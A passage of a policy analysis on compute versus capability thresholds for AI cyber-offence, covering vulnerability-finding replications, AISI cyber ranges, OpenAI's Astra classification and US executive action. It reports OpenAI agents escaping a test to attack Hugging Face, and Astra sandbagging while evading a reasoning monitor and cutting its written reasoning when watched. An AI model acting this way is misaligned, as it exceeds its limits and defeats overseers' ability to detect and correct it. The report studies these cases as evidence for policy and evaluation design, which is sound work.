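Critics of the first test said that Fort had done the hard part himself by picking out the right function. In the discussion thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared this to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort had conceded that his results were an upper bound on what the same models would achieve by searching a whole program. He replied that a good scaffold narrows the search anyway, as Anthropic's did. The second test supports him on the FreeBSD flaw, but he didn't report that the scanner had found the OpenBSD one.

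Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, gave five public models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability, with eight attempts per model for each flaw. The models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of the 80 attempts, and none of those three explained the flaw fully. When Semgrep supplied just the FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the flaw in all 16 of their attempts.

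Semgrep also complained that AISLE's prompts had described the flaws. Fort acknowledges that prompts in the first test often included hints about what to consider. Even with such a hint, most of the models he tested failed to explain the OpenBSD flaw. The second test used the same general prompts for every file, which answers most of this complaint, although Fort had tuned them to the broad class of memory flaws he was looking for.

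An academic test also counted against the small-model claim. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, chose six flaws that Mythos had found or probably found. They gave each model the right file, tools for reading the code and a second stage to review its findings, but no way to run the software. Each model had three attempts per flaw, 18 in total. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in five attempts, a Claude model in one and Kimi K2 in none. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7 but list the identifier of a model from May 2025, so it is unclear which model they tested.

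Kimi K2's result shows how much isolating the code can matter. The model found the FreeBSD flaw every time in AISLE's test but missed it in all three attempts when David and Gervais provided the files. It still submitted 21 suspected flaws across the six tasks, more than either of the other models. The models often settled early on a plausible flaw elsewhere in the file.

### Replications in other scaffolds

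Other teams had better results by dividing the work differently. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The model first planned how to split a file into sections, and a separate agent then examined each section. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. The two companies scored answers differently, but such a large change in the same model's results is good evidence that the scaffold matters for finding flaws.

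In Vidoc's scaffold, however, GPT-5.4 never found the OpenBSD flaw, and both models had only partial success on flaws in FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, another encryption library. Vidoc's results show that other companies' leading models could reproduce some of Mythos's findings, but neither model is small, so the results are not evidence about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

Niels Provos, the security engineer who added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, described his scaffold on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific. A coordinating agent reads a running journal of the investigation and decides which specialist agent should work next, but never reads the program being examined. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scaffold identified the OpenBSD flaw from the source code but didn't prove it. Provos then confirmed the flaw with Opus 4.6, partly by steering the model by hand.

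After Provos improved the scaffold, it found previously unreported flaws and bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one of them, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw and produced a test that confirmed it. An investigation cost $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. GLM 5.1 cost about as much as Sonnet because it used nearly three times as many tokens. Provos concluded that the orchestration mattered more than access to Mythos, but that the model still had to be good enough to use the orchestration. A smaller distilled version of Qwen 3.5 couldn't run the workflow.

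Specialised training may lower that requirement. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a scaffold of mostly fine-tuned open models that produces inputs to trigger a flaw, the step that a weak model might fail. It led to the discovery of five previously unreported flaws in four projects, but three were memory leaks, which rarely give an attacker control of a machine. General-purpose models did substantially worse in the same scaffold.

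Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in the outcome. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell security tools that would be worth less if access to Mythos were all a customer needed, and Anthropic sells Mythos. AISLE partly makes up for this by publishing its transcripts and the scanner's code, so others can repeat the tests. The confirmation from a FreeBSD maintainer is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on AISLE's scoring.

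### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent. Writing one is usually harder than finding the flaw, and none of AISLE's tests required it. But in the first test, Fort asked seven models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their plans looked plausible, but he never tested them, and no model proposed the method Mythos used to get around the main obstacle.

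Anthropic's clearest evidence of a jump in ability is in exploiting known flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a set of Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had already tried to exploit. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Both models started from the same flaws, so the difference was not in finding them.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. They gave each model the fix for the flaw, which reveals where it is, and up to 300 turns to build an attack. The eight public models routinely reached the flawed code and caused crashes, but only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, on one flaw and only inside OpenAI's own scaffold. Mythos did so on 18 of the 41 flaws in a plain scaffold. Coaching a model during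 the attempt could save time and money but didn't seem to get it past the barriers that had stopped it.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, a broader set, and Opus 4.6 on 15. The testers had switched off some standard defences, and Anthropic ran the trials of both models itself.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was much less certain. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 average, but a sharp rise in spending on finding vulnerabilities could also explain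 the increase. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Which model leads in finding flaws also depends on the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* compares models by the share of known flaws they found of one type common in web applications. Mythos ranked 15th of 17, behind an open-weight model. Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others, so its exact rank means little.

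Fort accepts that Mythos may be ahead in building exploits but argues that defenders need to find and fix flaws far more often than they need exploits. That is a fair point about defence, but compute thresholds exist because of what attackers might do. A cheap supply of new flaws is already useful to an attacker who can write exploits. A novice would need the model to write the exploit too, and nobody in this dispute has shown a small model doing that.

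### Which stages of an attack the evidence covers

The evidence that small models are capable is strongest for finding flaws, the first stage of an attack. Models almost certainly trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can recognise some serious flaws in code that a scaffold shows them, and a cheap scaffold can show them every file in an operating system. They still miss most of the harder flaws that people and larger models have found.

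The evidence is mixed for the second stage, confirming that a flaw is real. Several rounds of review helped GPT-OSS-20b on one function, but AISLE still needed coding assistants and people to sort the findings. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. If so, confirming flaws takes some of the same skill as exploiting them, and a small model that is weak at exploiting flaws would also be worse at confirming them.

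The only strong results for writing the exploit come from Mythos, and Anthropic didn't publish its training compute. That compute is probably well above both thresholds, but the announcement doesn't confirm it. An attacker also has to get into a network, move between its machines and avoid mistakes over many steps. No one tested small models on these tasks in April, although AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement by Mythos in simulations of such attacks.

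## May to September 2026: what tests of complete attacks show about larger models

Small models had some success at finding flaws in code in April 2026, but that is only the first stage of an attack. The best evidence for compute thresholds comes from tests of complete attacks. The first models to pass these tests came from the leading American developers, and models that anyone can download have only partly caught up.

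### The simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which an agent has to carry out a complete attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without login details and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move through the network until it reaches a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

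Each model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April, Mythos Preview became the first to complete the attack, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version in May. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), added results for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

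| Model | Date | Weights | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | closed | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | closed | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | closed | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | open | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | open | 17 | 1 of 10 |

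By July, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and one of them had completed 7 of 10 attempts.

Long attacks magnify differences between models. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that got past each one 93% of the time would complete about 10% of its attacks (0.93^32). At 98.4% per step, it would complete about 60%. This is a rough picture, since real steps vary in difficulty and models tend to stall at particular ones, but it helps explain how small models could do well at spotting a flaw in one function while much stronger models struggled to finish a whole attack.

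With only ten attempts per model, the rise from 3 to 6 completions could be luck. Two sets of ten runs with the same underlying success rate would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The Decoder reports two completions for GPT-5.5 rather than three, which does not affect the comparison.

Results from a second range support the view that the newer Mythos really was better. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, according to AISI. The newer version was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

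Researchers outside AISI also found large differences between models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) ran attacking agents on several sets of simulated networks and calls model capability "the dominant factor". Opus 4.6 beat every other model by a wide margin on every set. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading systems could complete some realistic attack tasks but were still far from reliable. They overlooked possible ways in, their results varied widely between runs, and they struggled with the long series of steps after the first break-in.

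These networks are easier targets than many real ones. AISI's first two ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested the effect of adding Opus 4.6 as a defender. In one scenario, the defending agent kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In another, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%.

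### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a tougher range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and automated protection on its machines. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research network and find its own route there, because AISI had not deliberately planted one.

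On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gave the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

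The models had some help. A configuration error let them reach internal systems from the start, so they did not have to break in from outside. AISI had switched off the safeguards that the models' public versions have, and a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. No security staff were watching. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, although its deputy chief technology officer thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks.

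None of this explains why one OpenAI model always succeeded and another always failed, since GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same range. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive abilities, found a smaller but still large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time. On a separate set of tasks involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra did better at every difficulty level except the highest, where neither model solved any tasks.

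The model matters a great deal in long attacks, which supports a rule that singles out the most advanced models but gives less support to a fixed threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra probably both took more than 10^25 operations to train, and if so, the EU threshold would put them in the same category.

### How much depends on the token budget

AISI also tests models on shorter, self-contained tasks and summarises the results as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

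In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. We can't tell exactly how far above, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time.

For these estimates, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep results comparable over the years, but this also lowers scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the limit to 50 million tokens and re-estimated the horizons.

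| Model | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A recent leading model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

These four figures provide the full comparison that most of the scaffold studies lacked. The weaker model with the large budget beats the stronger model with the small one. But when the budgets are equal, the stronger model is well ahead, by about 80 minutes at the small budget and about 10 hours at the large one.

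The rise from 2 hours to 14 with the extra tokens is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling.

log2(14 / 2) × 4.7 ≈ 13

Increasing its token budget twentyfold would therefore help a laboratory about as much as waiting a year for better models. This estimate is rough, especially because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not test the 14-hour horizon directly.

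Until late 2025, according to AISI, many models quickly stopped improving with more tokens because they lost track of their work or could not recover from errors. Working with Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. This favours the defenders of compute thresholds, because it suggests that a model must reach a certain quality before a large inference budget is useful. In long attacks, small models are therefore less able to make up for limited training with more inference than a fixed exchange rate between the two would imply.

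However, the proportional gains in the table are similar, at sixfold for the weaker model and sevenfold for the stronger one. The trend across models released over the past year is better evidence that newer models gain more. It is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Agents need more tokens for longer tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. If AISI had applied its usual limit of 2.5 million to that test, Mythos would have looked as incapable of a complete attack as every earlier model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends publishing a curve of results across budgets instead of a single score. It also warns that a curve can flatten because of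 the test's rules, even when the model could have used more compute.

Laws based on training compute do not count this spending, which can also go to many agents working together. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Decoder's report on Kimi K3. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and exchanged messages, so the attack came from a system larger than any one model.

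### Was Mythos on trend for its compute?

Some models did much better than others in AISI's tests of complete attacks. The results can't show that training compute is the reason, because AISI compares models by name and release date, and Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train Mythos.

Dean Ball, who criticised compute thresholds in 2024, has claimed that Mythos was on trend for its size and compute. If he is right, that supports the case for thresholds, because a regulator tracking training compute could have predicted the jump.

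Checking this would require a measure of Mythos's ability, its training compute, and a trend based on other models for which both are known. Only the measure of ability is available. Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of schedule, but it compared models by release date. A model can be ahead of schedule and still on trend for its compute if its developer used more compute than was usual at the time.

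If the compute used for leading models grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms are worth another doubling every nine months (the rate that Pistillo and co-authors cited), seven months of normal progress would combine a 2.2-fold increase in compute with algorithmic gains worth a factor of 1.7. To reach the same point through compute alone, Anthropic would have needed about 3.8 times the usual amount of compute.

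4^(7/12) × 2^(7/9) ≈ 3.8

Given Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months, this figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 12 times. Ball's claim is plausible, since a developer could well have trained one unusually large model. But it is also very hard to disprove, because almost any figure Anthropic might disclose would fit a range that wide.

Two other results suggest that compute is an incomplete explanation. The newer version of Mythos did better than the first, although it was not a new release, and AISI says that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its view of the frontier. It is not known how much training separated the two versions. GPT-5.5 also completed as many attacks on "The Last Ones" as the first Mythos did, and Epoch AI notes that sceptics have pointed to the two models' similar scores on a range of other cyber tests. If OpenAI used much less compute for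 GPT-5.5 than went into Mythos, something other than scale brought it to that level, but nobody can tell unless OpenAI publishes its own figure.

### How long the lead lasts

A defender of thresholds could set this dispute aside. As long as new abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, regulators can use a threshold to decide which models to examine, whatever the exact relationship between compute and ability. The threshold's practical value depends on how long those models remain the only ones with the new abilities.

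AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, paired two Chinese open-weight models with closed models of similar ability and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed like Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI estimated that, overall, the two models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

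The headline estimate understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails the best cyber models on complete attacks. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when it was released. AISI gives simulated networks less weight because it has many more short tasks, but the networks are more relevant to a regulator worried about complete attacks.

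CAISI reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2 by looking at general ability. It judged the model comparable to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

How far Kimi K3 lagged behind the leading models depends on what one counts. Moonshot released it on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and it completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. No model of any kind had done that before April, and Kimi K3 was intended for open release. But it was much less reliable than the leading models. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws from the April dispute, it never managed to run its own code, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

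An attacker who can keep trying may not need a high success rate. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, although a real company's staff might notice the attack after only a few attempts.

Open models were also cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, using the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro's low price is of little use in long attacks if the model stalls early, but it matters more on short tasks. Where V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both succeeded every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

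Distillation might explain part of the narrowing gap. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

AISI measured the lag in months, so its result does not establish that the followers used less training compute than the leaders, or less than 10^25 operations. The EU threshold misses open models trained with less than that. It covers the developer of an open model trained with more, but anyone who has downloaded the parameters can remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. The compute used to train the first model that completes an attack is therefore a poor guide to who can carry one out half a year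 later.

A threshold could still give a regulator some warning. If it led to prompt testing of each new leading model, defenders would have a few months to repair their systems before a downloadable model had the same abilities. The NCSC expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. AISI is more cautious about extrapolating because the models it matched in July predate the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5, and open developers may take longer to reproduce that jump.

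## June 2026 onward: classifying models by tested capability

The EU's compute threshold probably puts GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the same category, despite their very different results on AISI's hardest network. A capability threshold could separate them because it classifies models by what they do in tests. OpenAI published capability thresholds for its own models in December 2023. In June 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to create one for cyber abilities.

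### How OpenAI classified Astra

To set a capability threshold, someone chooses a harm and tasks that represent it. An evaluator then elicits the model's best performance on those tasks and compares it with the threshold. Every step involves judgement, as OpenAI's decision about Astra shows.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High, and it later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High as well. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

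On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached that level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws from the April dispute. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the same software that had become public between June and August. On this test, Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

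OpenAI's definition concerns unknown flaws, so tests on known flaws are only a stand-in for the harm it describes. OpenAI therefore also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the definition requires "many" systems and doesn't say how many. Another company with the same results could have rated its model only High without breaking its own rules.

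OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting as proxies for that ability and compares the scores with numerical thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also compares Astra's scores with those of human experts. On three of the tests, much depends on how refusals are treated.

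| Test | Line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions about things people usually learn only by working in a laboratory. Astra's score is equivalent to 38 correct answers, and it refused or only partly answered about 16 other questions. Astra passes only if those count as successes, which is how OpenAI counts them to get an upper bound on the model's ability. By that count Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

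This approach requires the developer to show that a model is below the threshold, instead of waiting for proof that it is above. That seems right for severe harms, although it will produce more false positives as tests get easier for new models. OpenAI thinks two of the four tests may already be too easy to be informative and is considering retiring them. Heim and Koessler warned about this kind of turnover.

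Crossing the Critical threshold affected Astra's development as well as its release. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model's parameters, paused internal work that didn't meet new security requirements, and gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result itself, so the system depends on a company being willing to delay its own product.

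### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after declining to sign a very similar draft. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change shortened the government's period of early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention training compute. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to decide what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

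The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The section states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

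The order covers only cyber abilities, whereas the Biden order also had a separate threshold for biological models. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks. Thirty days should be enough to run an existing test, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than two days. It is too short to build a new test of that kind, since AISI took five months to build Zero Energy.

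Participation may not be entirely voluntary in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. This gives companies a reason to cooperate even though the order imposes no penalty for refusing.

### The confidential framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's role in the programme without naming the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access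 to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted Astra for government review and that the review had been "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose that a review took place, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA designated Astra or whether the agency's standard resembles OpenAI's Critical level.

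Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train a model to fail them. OpenAI also had to replace a public benchmark because Astra might have seen the answers. But the government could describe the threshold itself in words, as OpenAI does, without revealing any tasks. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a classified standard lets officials widen or narrow their review without telling anyone.

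Secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies that had read the rules were large, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for the rules to be published. A small developer that hasn't seen the criteria can't judge whether its model is likely to meet them, although it can ask the government.

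In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected instead that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. They have secure facilities, so they could check a classified test without making it public, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

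### Developments through November 2026

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside evaluation. Companies are to monitor cyber, biological and chemical capabilities during training and deployment. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord doesn't set detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. So two companies could both comply even if one used a weak scaffold and the other a strong one. Sanger's *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026) adds that, despite existing safeguards, companies discovered nearly all of the summer's incidents with AI agents only after they happened.

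The American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make reviews mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would test the models' cyber abilities and whether they could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, extendable by another 30. A developer could generally deploy the model only after following the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

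It is doubtful that the government has enough people to do this testing. CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political influence over the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more money. The NSA has its own resources, but the public can't check its work either.

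The White House has also promised a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) gives the deadline as 120 days, which would be early February 2027 if counted from 4 October, when Trump announced the task force responsible for the report.

### Why one model can get different results

A capability threshold needs a result that depends only on the model, but test scores also depend on how the evaluator runs it. If a regulator set the threshold at cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours, the current leading models would, by AISI's estimates, be well below it with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and well above it with 50 million. David and Gervais found that the choice of scaffold can have a similar effect.

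OpenAI tried several scaffolds and ways of prompting Astra, but it describes the results as a lower bound. Longer runs, fine-tuning or a different scaffold could reveal more capability. In capability tests, success on a well-designed task is therefore stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than failure is that it isn't, since a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't try hard enough.

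Refusals can produce a misleadingly low score even when the evaluator uses a good scaffold. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench, and a regulator who relied on that score would have placed one of Anthropic's most capable models below every capability threshold. A developer can test a version of its model with fewer refusals, but an outside evaluator needs the developer's help to do the same.

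Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be harder to detect because the model would appear to be trying. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then told them to hide the sandbagging too, and had a monitor check their written reasoning for signs of it. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's, and it caught none of Astra's on a programming test.

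OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly. The experiment measured whether Astra could hide sandbagging when told to, so it isn't evidence that the model did this on its own in the tests used to classify it. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored but didn't ask it to evade detection, the monitor caught about as much sandbagging as before.

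A model would have to recognise a test before it could choose to underperform on it. OpenAI lists this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, as a limitation of its own safety results. In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy inside a test environment. Astra wrote much less of its reasoning when told that a monitor would read it, and some successful attacks at the highest effort settings included no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack. But actions are less revealing in a capability test, where a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake.

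### Testing after training

Capability tests also come late. OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the night of 6 August, when people inside the company were already using Astra. Anyone who had stolen its parameters the week before would have had a model that OpenAI later rated Critical. Testing at intervals during training reduces this delay but can't remove it, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it.

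The tests can be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws. Good elicitation gives a model tools and time and pushes it to keep trying, and an escape from the test would do the most damage under those same conditions. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its isolation and monitoring, and it didn't restart one large run until 28 August. An outside evaluator would need comparable security, which adds to the cost of independent testing.

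A new scaffold can also make a classification outdated. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI knew about this system because it had built it, but a developer may have no reason to repeat its tests if an outside company or an attacker builds a better scaffold.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

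Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them but doesn't specify which tests to use, as Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. It covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

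The Code's safety and security chapter requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of both underestimating a model and being deceived by it. Its suggested methods include fine-tuning the model and changing its inference compute, scaffold and tools. At a minimum, elicitation must match what the relevant kind of attacker could manage. It must also reflect how people are expected to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools, so developers must consider the systems they plan to build and the ones they know people already use with similar models.

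This deals with scaffolds much more directly than Annex XIII's phrase "the tools it has access to". A developer would not meet the standard if it tested a model in a bare prompt, knowing that customers ran similar models as agents with a command line. The reference to attackers matters too, because any serious attacker could make the cheap improvements that Wei and colleagues made to their cyber agent, so a test that leaves them out is inadequate.

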